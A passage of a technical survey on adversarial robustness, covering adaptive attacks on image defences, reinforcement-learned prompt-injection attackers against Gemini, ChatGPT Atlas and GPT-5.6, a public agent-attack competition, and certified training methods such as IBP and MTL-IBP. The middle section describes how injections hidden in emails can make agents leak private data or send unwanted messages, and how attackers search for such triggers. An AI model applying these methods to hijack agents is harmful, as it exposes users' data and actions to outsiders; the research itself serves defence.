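The defence combines an ordinary classifier with ten detectors, one for each class. Adversarial training trains each detector to give low scores to images of other classes, even when those images are perturbed. When the classifier labels an image a dog, the dog detector scores it, and the defence rejects the image if the score is below a threshold. An attacker must therefore fool both the classifier and the detector for the predicted class.

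Yin and colleagues' own attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. The defence, however, checks only the detector for the class the classifier predicts, and the highest score may come from another detector. Suppose the classifier labels a cat a dog, the dog detector gives −1, the truck detector gives 0.5 and the threshold is 0. The attack raises the truck score, but the defence keeps rejecting the image because the dog score is below the threshold. The attack's loss could rise indefinitely without producing a success, as the cross-entropy can in the example from Robey and colleagues.

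Tramèr and colleagues instead fixed a target class t and maximised

L(x′, t) = M(x′, t) if M(x′, t) < κ, and hₜ(x′) otherwise

Here M is the classifier's logit for t minus its highest other logit, hₜ is the score from the detector for t, and κ is a small positive constant. The attack raises M until the classifier predicts t by a margin of κ, then optimises only hₜ. The attack ran for 100 PGD steps on each wrong class and kept the best result. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

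A second version of the defence drops the classifier and predicts the class with the highest detector score. Its accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, below that of ordinary PGD training. Doubling the number of attack steps and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point, so the remaining accuracy may be partly real.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

The same kinds of mistake still occurred in 2024, when Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and feeds them to one network, which has a classifier attached to each of several layers. A rule called CrossMax combines the classifiers' predictions by rescaling the scores so that no single layer or class dominates, then giving each class its third-highest score across the layers.

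Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the best known results, without adversarial training. They also showed that an unlimited attack aimed at the class "cat" produces cat-like features, which is typical of robust networks. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the released code and attacked it at ε = 8/255. The table gives the accuracy after each successive improvement to their PGD attack.

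| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on a copy with a simple mean instead of CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, averaged over randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this attack and a version of APGD | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The largest single drop in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax while building the perturbations. These perturbations still fooled the full defence, including CrossMax, so CrossMax had mostly made adversarial examples harder for the attack to find.

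A check on the original attack could have revealed the problem. Zhang and colleagues retrained the network's last layer so that every input had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack on it. A sound attack should always succeed on such a network, but this one succeeded only 60% of the time.

The results come from 100 test images, so the sampling error is about three points, far too small to explain a fall of 51 points. They don't cover the larger and adversarially trained versions of the defence, which its developers hadn't released.

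Attacks can contain mistakes as well. In the first version of their report, Zhang and colleagues ran several attacks in sequence and measured each perturbation from the previous attack's output rather than the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the permitted ε. Fort found the error. The corrected PGD attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the originals. This is a sensible precaution because accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy only if every perturbation is within the limit.

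### Automated search and language-model agents

Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their thirteen cases that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". No single strategy worked on every defence, which supports this, but none of the attacks needed a new technique, so a program might find such attacks by searching through combinations of known techniques.

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built a search that treats an adaptive attack as a combination of reusable parts and looks for a combination that works on the defence at hand. Tested on 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack for ten of them, and about as many or slightly more for the rest. The search chooses among known parts, so it would presumably miss an attack that needs a part outside its list, such as the loss for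 Yin and colleagues' detectors.

Language models can write new parts themselves. The first version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for this task, contains 51 working implementations of image defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a course on evaluating robustness. An agent, a language model that can read files and run code, receives a defence's code and 1,000 images and must return altered versions of the images within the permitted ε. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its clean accuracy.

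General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues divided the work into four steps. The agent first gets the defence to classify an image, then makes the calculation differentiable, then runs FGSM and finally runs a multi-step attack. With Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed the first step for 31 of the 51 research implementations, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Of the 40 failures, 29 happened before the agent had a usable gradient. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that that version doesn't have. The agent never found the right fix when its gradients pointed in a useless direction.

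Results improved within months. The July 2025 conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research implementations and 79% of the simplified ones. The strongest ensemble of agents broke 37% and 87%. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do.

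A break in this benchmark doesn't necessarily refute a published claim. A defence with 85% clean accuracy counts as broken if an attack reduces its accuracy below 42.5%. If its developers had claimed 40% robust accuracy, reproducing their own result would count as a break. An attack that left 44% would not count, even if they had claimed 57% and the attack refuted them. Carlini and colleagues also acknowledge that some implementations may be simplified or poorly tuned.

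The claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated looks too strong, though no fixed attack has replaced the expert. Agents can write working attacks on more than a third of real implementations, following steps that people designed. An agent's failure is weak evidence that a defence is robust, since the agent may simply have been unable to run the code.

### Warning signs in published results

A reader can often spot a weak evaluation from its own results. Accuracy should reach zero when the attacker may change the image without limit, because the attacker can then replace it with an image of another class. If some images are still classified correctly, the attack has missed adversarial examples that must exist. The speech defence among the thirteen had the same problem: its developers' attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the change, while Tramèr and colleagues' attack always succeeded.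 Accuracy that barely falls when ε rises substantially is also suspicious.

A black-box attack that beats the white-box ones, as Square did on the k-winners-take-all network, is a clear sign of masked gradients. Random sampling that finds adversarial examples gradient-based attacks miss is equally suspicious, as are one-step attacks that beat multi-step ones. An adaptive attack that does no better than one that ignores the defence is probably badly designed, as in the original tests of mixup inference.

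If accuracy keeps falling as the attack takes more steps, the attack hasn't converged and the reported accuracy is too high. The ensemble-diversity defence had 48% accuracy after ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%, and taking more steps reduced it to 20% after 50 steps and 10% after 250. Further steps made no difference, but three random starts per image reduced it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original, succeeded on the remaining images.

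Passing these checks doesn't establish robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat Athalye and colleagues' five signs of masked gradients as a sufficient test, although the signs miss some cases. For example, GAIRAT's accuracy hardly changed with more attack steps. The checks also don't replace reading the attack's loss function, which is where Yin and colleagues' evaluation went wrong.

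## Trained attackers for deployed language models

Developers also train large language models on attacks, but the attacker writes text instead of changing pixels. Most of this work concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise new emails, and one email contains an instruction to forward the rest to a stranger. The model receives the request and the email as a single stream of text and may follow the instructions in both.

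According to *PIPETTE* (2026), companies and academic researchers commonly run an automated attacker against a model before release, then train the model on the injections that worked. They may train it to imitate a safe response or to prefer a safe response over a hijacked one. They may also use reinforcement learning that rewards the model for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection.

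### Google DeepMind's attacks on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this for its Gemini models. In the main tests, the attacker writes a text, called a trigger, meant to make Gemini send the attacker private information from the conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker can't see the conversation, so one trigger has to work across many conversations.

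Google DeepMind didn't train an attacker for this purpose. It used three search procedures that repeatedly revised a trigger according to Gemini's response:

- In the actor-critic attack, one language model proposes triggers and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini will make the function call the attacker wants.
- Beam search adds random fragments of text and keeps those that raise this probability.
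- TAP, a tree search, sees only Gemini's output and measures how many edits separate it from the desired call.

An attack succeeded only if Gemini made the call with the private information in it.

Another language model wrote thousands more triggers, using the successful ones as examples. To obtain a safe response to each, Shi and colleagues extended the prompt with a warning against exposing private data. They then fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on the responses that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. They also applied reinforcement learning.

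The table gives the percentage of held-out conversations in which each attack's best trigger succeeded. Each attack ran a new search against each model. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor-critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
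| Beam search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

Attack success rates fell by an average of 47 percentage points, but an attacker can choose the most effective method. TAP's success rate fell by about half for email and hardly at all for the calendar. Beam search's complete failure on the calendar is therefore weak evidence that Gemini 2.5 is robust there.

Shi and colleagues also tested 1,799 prompts with triggers developed against Gemini 2.0, which succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. They acknowledge that testing only these older attacks would have led them to overestimate the robustness of Gemini 2.5.

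The two models differ in much more than adversarial training, so the table doesn't isolate its effect. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made it easier to attack in natural language, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow injected ones better. In the calendar test, a simple warning in the prompt worked better than adversarial training, reducing TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But the warning may also stop the model from sharing data when the user wants it to, and Shi and colleagues think it probably suits their narrow test unusually well.

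### OpenAI's attacker for its browser agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained with reinforcement learning. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click, type and send messages for the user. OpenAI trained a language model to write prompt injections that make this agent carry out harmful tasks, some dozens or hundreds of steps long.

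Before submitting an injection, the attacker can test it in a simulator that returns the agent's reasoning and actions, then revise it and try again. OpenAI doesn't give a formula for the reward but describes a success signal that is rare and comes only after many steps. As in LAS-AT, reinforcement learning can use such a signal because it needs only a score for each attempt.

In one example, the attacker planted an email that led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI trained new versions of the agent against the attacker, prioritizing attacks that still worked, and released one to all Atlas users. The announcement contains no attack success rates from before or after the update. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to say whether successful injections had measurably decreased, according to BusinessGhana's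 *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*.

### GPT-Red and the training of GPT-5.6

OpenAI published figures for a later attacker, GPT-Red, in July 2026 (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). OpenAI trained the attacker from the language model GPT-5.5, with about as much compute as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model.

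GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacker and a defender train against each other. Each round begins with an ordinary task for the defender, a goal for the attacker and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as the body of an email. The attacker drafts an injection, tests it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version. It gets no reward if the injection breaks the rules, for example by being too long. Otherwise, its reward depends on whether the defender carried out the attacker's goal. The defender's reward depends on resisting the injection and completing the user's task, so it can't do well by refusing to act.

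Early versions with a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different weaknesses. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each. For the same number of queries, an untrained attacker that tested drafts on the defender and revised them succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts. L2L's attackers similarly needed information about the current classifier.

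OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a shorter announcement, explains that the finished attacker generated injections for training GPT-5.6, the model OpenAI wanted to protect. GPT-5.6 did not take part in the self-play. Wallace and colleagues trained on the weaker half of one set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out some datasets and all agentic coding tasks.

The results vary widely between tests:

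- GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the user's own message instead of in outside material.
- It resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate the defender's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.
- When GPT-Red attacked it in a copy of a public competition's scenarios, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded.
- On the held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks, it resisted between just over half and 89%, although grading errors and ambiguous cases make a perfect score impossible on some tests.

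These are all OpenAI's own tests. The first three mostly measure resistance to the attacker whose output GPT-5.6 had trained on. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios, but it had trained only against defenders up to GPT-5.5. A harder test would continue training the attacker against GPT-5.6. Comparing successive models also can't separate the effect of GPT-Red from other changes in training.

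An experiment with a smaller model isolates the effect better. Wallace and colleagues trained the model against three attackers: a fixed language model, the same kind of attacker able to test its drafts, and one that learned through self-play. The self-play attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender on held-out direct injections.

OpenAI also reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the competition's scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Some of this advantage comes from access to the target. GPT-5.5, which was not trained as an attacker, roughly matched the humans with a single attempt and did much better when it could test its drafts on the target.

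### Self-play compared with fixed attacks

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed controlled study that examines harmful requests from users instead of injections. One language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to make the harm less obvious, or a harmless request to make it look suspicious, and the defender answers the result. In both roles, the model can reason privately before it writes.

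A separate model, WildGuard, judges whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gets one reward if its answer is harmless and another if it refuses a harmful request or complies with a harmless one. Failing either condition brings a penalty equal to that reward. If both rewards are worth 1, the defender scores 2 for refusing a harmful request, −2 for giving a harmful answer to one, and 0 for refusing a harmless request. The attacker receives the opposite score, plus a reward for keeping the original request's intent. Both roles also earn a small reward for following the required format.

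The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, an openly available model with 14 billion parameters. The first three columns give the percentage of disguised harmful requests that succeeded on three benchmarks, so lower is better. The fourth gives the percentage of suspicious-looking but harmless requests that the model answered. The last shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's on ordinary requests. "Ordinary examples" means training also included normal conversations.

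| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | Harmless answered | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 16.9 | 74.2 | 13.1 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Fixed attacks | 9.4 | 51.4 | 8.3 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 5.4 | 27.2 | 4.6 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Fixed attacks, ordinary examples | 12.2 | 50.5 | 8.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, ordinary examples | 8.0 | 37.2 | 6.4 | 96.9 | 38.1 |
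| Self-play, no private reasoning | 4.7 | 30.8 | 3.1 | 94.8 | 37.7 |

Self-play reduced successful attacks more than training on fixed attacks, whether or not training included ordinary examples. It also made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests. When ordinary examples were included, training another model took almost the same time with either method, so extra compute probably doesn't explain the gain. But the defender in self-play sees newly written attacks throughout training, and these might help even if the attacker never learned. OpenAI's comparison with a fixed language model as the attacker is evidence that the attacker's learning helps too.

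The version without private reasoning did better than the full method on all three attack benchmarks. Private reasoning mattered more for Llama 3.1, another open model, which answered 53% of the harmless requests without it and 94% with it.

Training only the attacker against a fixed defender made its attacks repetitive, with 86.3% of them using the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. OpenAI saw a similar loss of variety with a single defender.

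Liu and colleagues also prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt, where "safe" means only that the judge model gives the answer a score of at least zero. They assume that a refusal scores zero. The defender can always refuse, so its equilibrium score is at least zero. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would switch to it, so no such prompt exists. The proof doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and training can cycle forever even in a game with a linear classifier. After self-play, an attack that plans over several turns of conversation still succeeded 66% of the time against the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 76% before.

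### Judging attacks without an ε

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the predicted label differs from the known correct one. For language models, a program can check some outcomes, such as whether an agent sent a particular email, but others require a judge model. Errors in judging affect both the training and the measurements. Wallace and colleagues give an example in which the system's instructions forbid special symbols and the attacker asks for a reply in Chinese. The automatic check counts the Chinese characters as a violation, so the attacker earns a reward even though the defender has done nothing harmful.

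No ε limits the search either. GPT-Red may edit only certain text and sometimes has to keep to a length or format, but these rules leave an enormous number of possibilities. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. A small ε is also meant to keep the correct label the same, whereas a new sentence in an email can change what the model should do. For example, a request to share a document may be an attack in one conversation and what the user wants in another.

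No certificate covers every text an attacker could send to a deployed language model. Shi and colleagues note that formal worst-case guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings.

### Tests by outsiders

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public competition in attacking AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final answer. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the answer. The competition wasn't fully independent, since the paper's co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were tested. But the participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

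Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lowest rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success after 200 attempts at the 0.5% rate, and about a 50% chance after eight attempts at the 8.5% rate. Successes kept accumulating at a steady rate, so participants showed no sign of running out of working attacks.

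Gemini 2.5 Pro was more vulnerable to the competition's participants than the 12 other models, even though Google DeepMind had adversarially trained the Gemini 2.5 family. The competition didn't include a version of the model without this training, so the result doesn't show that the training failed.

GPT-5.6 came too late for this competition, but OpenAI replayed the competition's human-written attacks on the model. Only one was graded a success, and a human reviewer attributed that to a grading error. The participants had written the attacks for older models, however, and Gemini 2.5 also looked much more robust against old attacks than new ones. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held five more rounds between early 2026 and August, which let people attack newer models directly.

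Academic researchers have also tested one another's defences. *SecPO* (2026) introduces a training method for resisting injections and compares the resulting model with Meta-SecAlign, an earlier adversarially trained model. The most successful of three adaptive attacks worked 94.0% of the time on Meta-SecAlign and 13.3% on the new model. Only the Meta-SecAlign result is an outside test, because the new model's developers tested it themselves.

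## Certified training with computed bounds

Certified training calculates an upper bound on the worst-case loss and adjusts the network to reduce that bound, rather than the loss on the examples that an attack finds. If the bound is low enough for an image, it proves that no permitted change to the image alters the prediction.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to get such a bound is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, one layer at a time. It describes the inputs to a layer by their centres μ and radii r, so that each input lies between μ − r and μ + r. At the first layer, μ is the image and every radius is ε. A linear layer with weights W and biases b outputs Wx + b, so its outputs have

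centre = Wμ + b

radius = |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. An input that moves by r changes an output by |w| r, and in the worst case all these changes push the output in the same direction, so they add up. The margin of the linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) could fall by 3.5ε for the same reason.

A ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so IBP applies it to both limits, turning l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u). The next linear layer uses half their sum as the centre and half their difference as the radius of its input interval.

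Suppose a network has two inputs, both centred on 0.5 with radius 0.1. The first hidden unit has weights (2, −1), so its centre is 0.5, its radius is 0.3 and its limits are 0.2 and 0.8. The ReLU leaves these limits unchanged. The second hidden unit has weights (1, −1), so its limits are −0.2 and 0.2, which the ReLU turns into 0 and 0.2. Let the score be twice the first unit minus the second. Its centre is then 0.9 and its radius 0.7, so IBP proves that the score is at least 0.2, while the true minimum is 0.4.

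With several classes, the worst-case margin against a wrong class i is the lower limit of the correct class's logit minus the upper limit of the wrong one's. If mᵢ is this margin, the training loss is the cross-entropy at these margins:

L_IBP = ln( 1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ) )

where the sum covers the wrong classes. For example, let the correct logit lie between 2 and 4, one wrong logit between −1 and 1, and another between 0 and 2.5. The worst-case margins are 1 and −0.5, and the loss is 1.10. The negative margin means that IBP can't certify this image, although the network may still be robust on it. The cross-entropy can only rise when a margin falls, so L_IBP is never below the true worst-case loss.

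### Looseness and its effect on the network

IBP bounds each neuron separately, which causes the looseness described earlier for two hidden units with equal values. If both units equal ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, and the output is their difference, the output is always 0. But IBP gives each unit limits of 0 and 1, so it computes an output range of −1 to 1. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), which compares the main methods, cites results showing that these errors grow exponentially with a network's depth.

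For a network trained in the usual way, the resulting limits are far too wide to prove anything. IBP training works because it changes the network until the limits become useful. Suppose the output in the example is w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the two identical units. The true range has width |w₁ + w₂|, while IBP computes |w₁| + |w₂|. The IBP width is too large only when the weights have opposite signs, so reducing the IBP loss discourages weights that cancel each other. But ordinary networks use cancellation in useful computations, and losing it reduces clean accuracy.

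Mao and colleagues measured this restriction by dividing the radius of the tightest possible box around the outputs by the radius that IBP computes. A ratio near 1 means IBP is almost exact and the weights are heavily restricted. At small ε, the methods with the highest certified accuracy had the lowest ratios, close to 0. At larger ε, there was no clear pattern, and relaxing the restriction could reduce certified accuracy.

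Training with IBP is also difficult at first, because the bounds of an untrained network can be enormous. Developers therefore raise ε gradually from zero. Early versions needed hundreds of epochs for this. In 2021, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues shortened the schedule with a special initialisation, an extra penalty early in training and batch normalisation.

### Linear relaxations and CROWN-IBP

A tighter method encloses each ReLU between two straight lines instead of two constants. Only an unstable ReLU, whose input can be either negative or positive, needs this treatment, since any other ReLU is already linear over its range. If the input x has limits l < 0 < u, Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, give the lines as

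c·x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l)

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. In the example with two identical units, the upper line is 0.5x + 0.5. With c = 0.5, the first unit is at most 0.5x + 0.5 and the second at least 0.5x, so their difference is at most 0.5. The same argument gives a lower limit of −0.5. The range is half as wide as the one from IBP because the terms in x cancel. A poor choice of c loses the benefit: with c = 0 or c = 1, the range is again −1 to 1.

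The verification method CROWN carries such lines from the output back to the input. It first requires limits on the input of every ReLU, and computing all of them with lines is too slow for training. CROWN-IBP, which Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, gets these limits from IBP and uses lines only to bound the final output. A later version bounds the loss directly instead of each class separately, which reduces the computation by a factor equal to the number of classes.

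Unstable ReLUs can also be removed. Han and Kim take an adversarially trained network, replace some of its most influential unstable ReLUs with linear functions, and continue the adversarial training. They report higher certified robustness without certified training.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Training on a tighter bound often gives a worse network, even though the bound is closer to the worst-case loss. Mao and colleagues write that the loosest relaxation, the IBP box, is still the most effective for training. Jovanović and colleagues explained why in 2022. According to the summaries in *CTBENCH* and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, they found that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and very sensitive to small changes in the weights, which makes it harder to minimise.

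A jump can arise even with a single ReLU. Let its input z range from −1 to u, and let the output be z − ReLU(z), which is never above 0. A common rule sets the slope c of the lower line to 1 if u is greater than 1 and to 0 otherwise, since this leaves the smaller area between the two lines. At u = 0.99, the rule gives c = 0 and an upper bound of 0.99 on the output. At u = 1.01, it gives c = 1 and an upper bound of 0. Just below the jump, following the gradient reduces u, although raising u slightly would bring the bound to 0. The IBP bound is looser, but it rises smoothly from 0.99 to 1.01 over the same range.

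The paradox doesn't hold everywhere. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned IBP and CROWN-IBP thoroughly on CIFAR-10. At ε = 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy, compared with 69.18% and 55.99% for IBP. At 8/255, IBP's certified accuracy was about a point higher. CROWN-IBP can shift from its tighter bounds to plain IBP bounds during training, and the best settings at 8/255 made this shift almost complete. So the explanation from Jovanović and colleagues seems to matter more for large perturbations, at least for this method.

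### Methods that combine attacks with bounds

An attack underestimates the worst-case loss and IBP overestimates it, so several methods train on something in between.

COLT (Balunović and Vechev, 2020) trains the network in stages. It computes a region that contains every value the early layers can produce for a permitted input, then runs an attack inside that region and trains the later layers on the points the attack finds. On CIFAR-10 it reached 60.5% certified accuracy at 2/255, well above the IBP results of the time, but only 27.5% at 8/255.

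SABR, by Müller and colleagues, runs PGD on the image and then applies IBP to a small box around the adversarial example. The box has radius λε, with λ between 0 and 1, and SABR shifts the centre where necessary to keep the box inside the original ball. Suppose ε is 8 levels out of 255, λ is 0.1, and PGD has raised a pixel by the full 8 levels. SABR moves the centre back to 7.2, so the box covers increases of 6.4 to 8 levels for that pixel. IBP is much more accurate on a small box, but the worst input may lie outside it.

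TAPS splits the network in two. IBP computes a box for the outputs of the first part, and PGD searches that box for the values that most increase the loss when passed through the second part. The first step overestimates the worst-case loss and the second underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. TAPS runs a separate PGD search for each class, which takes a lot of compute. A variant called STAPS starts from the small box that SABR uses.

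The simplest combination is MTL-IBP, from De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*. Its loss is a weighted average:

(1 − α) · L(θ, x_adv, y) + α · L_IBP(θ, x, y)

where x_adv is the adversarial example from an ordinary attack. With α = 0 this is adversarial training, which gives a network that resists attacks but is very hard to certify. With α = 1 it is IBP training, which gives a network that is easy to certify but less accurate on clean images. The IBP loss can be so large that a tiny α is enough. If the adversarial loss is 0.8 and the IBP loss 20.8, then α = 0.01 gives a total of 1.0, a fifth of which comes from IBP.

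For intermediate values of α, the loss may be above or below the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss no longer proves that the network is robust. The same is true of SABR and TAPS. The certificates are still valid because they come from a separate verifier that the developer runs on the finished network. The verifier usually combines linear relaxations with branch and bound, a search that splits unstable ReLUs into their two linear pieces. This search can in principle decide every case, but it sometimes takes impractically long.

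The best α depends on the perturbation size. De Palma and colleagues found the best balance between clean and certified accuracy with α from 0.001 to 0.01 for ε = 2/255, and around 0.5 for ε = 8/255. Branch and bound works well for small perturbations, so training can rely less on IBP there. As α rises, clean accuracy falls steadily, while certified accuracy can rise and then fall.

Being able to adjust the mix of attack and bound seems to matter more than exactly how a method combines them. De Palma and colleagues also tried averaging the margins or the logarithms of the losses, instead of the losses themselves. With careful tuning, all of these methods and SABR performed similarly. The rest of the training procedure can matter more. Fan and Li had earlier used the MTL-IBP loss with α = 0.5 in a staged procedure like COLT's, and IBP alone could certify the resulting network on 26.22% of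 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. With the newer initialisation and regularisation, the same loss and α gave 34.61%.

A closer match to the worst-case loss didn't reliably help either. De Palma and colleagues estimated that loss on 100 held-out images by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each margin. At 2/255, the networks with the best balance had trained on losses well above the estimate, and therefore above the true worst case, since the estimate is an upper bound. Values of α that tracked the estimate more closely gave worse networks.

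### Results from CTBench

Papers on certified training often copied their baseline results from earlier work that used different training schedules, verifiers and time limits. Mao and colleagues built CTBench, a library that runs every method with the same seven-layer convolutional network. They tuned each method systematically and corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. Almost every method improved, and IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 rose from the published 52.85% to 55.99%, a gain as large as those reported for some new methods.

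Each cell below shows clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in that order. EDAC is a more recent form of adversarial training. The last column gives the compute needed for one training update relative to an ordinary update, where M is the number of attack steps.

| Training method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 | Cost per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67 / 72.41 / ≈ 0 | 78.71 / 35.93 / ≈ 0 | M + 1 |
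| EDAC | 89.18 / 72.42 / ≈ 0 | 78.95 / 42.48 / ≈ 0 | M + 1 |
| IBP | 67.49 / 56.10 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.48 / 35.28 | 2 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.28 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.77 / 32.59 | – |
| SABR | 77.86 / 65.56 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 36.11 / 35.34 | M + 2 |
| TAPS | 74.44 / 62.62 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.69 / 35.25 | grows with the number of classes |
| STAPS | 77.05 / 66.09 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.54 / 35.11 | TAPS plus M + 1 |
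| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 67.69 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 36.02 / 35.41 | M + 2 |

For the networks with certified training, the lower bound on robust accuracy from the proof is close to the upper bound from the attack. At 2/255, robust accuracy lies between 64.41% and 67.69% for the MTL-IBP network and between 55.99% and 56.10% for the IBP network.

The approximate zeros for PGD and EDAC mean that the verifier failed to certify the images tested, not that the networks are easy to fool. Mao and colleagues tried the first ten test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds each and certified none. Ten images are too few to establish a value near zero, because a verifier that could certify 20% of all images would still certify none of the ten about one time in nine.

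At 8/255, the newer methods have barely improved on IBP's certified accuracy. MTL-IBP leads by 0.13 points, or 13 test images, though its clean accuracy is almost six points higher. At 2/255, the newer methods substantially improve both certified and clean accuracy.

### What certified training costs

IBP needs only two passes per update, so it takes much less computation than PGD training with many steps. SABR and MTL-IBP have to compute both the attack and the bounds. An MTL-IBP update takes three times as much computation as an ordinary one with the single-step attack that De Palma and colleagues used in most of their experiments, and ten times as much with the eight-step attack they used for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. TAPS can take more. If the second part of the network accounts for a fifth of the computation, a ten-step attack on each of ten classes brings the total to the equivalent of about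 24 ordinary updates, compared with 12 for SABR.

Proving robustness after training can take longer than the training itself. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports times for AD-CERT, a method that needs one more forward pass per update than MTL-IBP. On part of an Nvidia A100 GPU, training for 2/255 took 7.4 hours and certification took 72.5 hours, an average of 26 seconds per test image. For 8/255, training took 4.4 hours and certification took 9.9 hours. The 8/255 network was trained with a much larger share of IBP loss, which probably let the faster verifiers decide whether more of the images were robust.

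### Comparison with adversarially trained networks

CTBench allows a fair comparison with adversarial training because the architecture and the 50,000 training images are the same. At 2/255, PGD training's clean accuracy is almost ten points higher than MTL-IBP's, and its accuracy under attack is 4.7 points higher. At 8/255, SABR seems to match PGD training under attack, with 36.11% accuracy compared with 35.93%, but its clean accuracy is 26 points lower.

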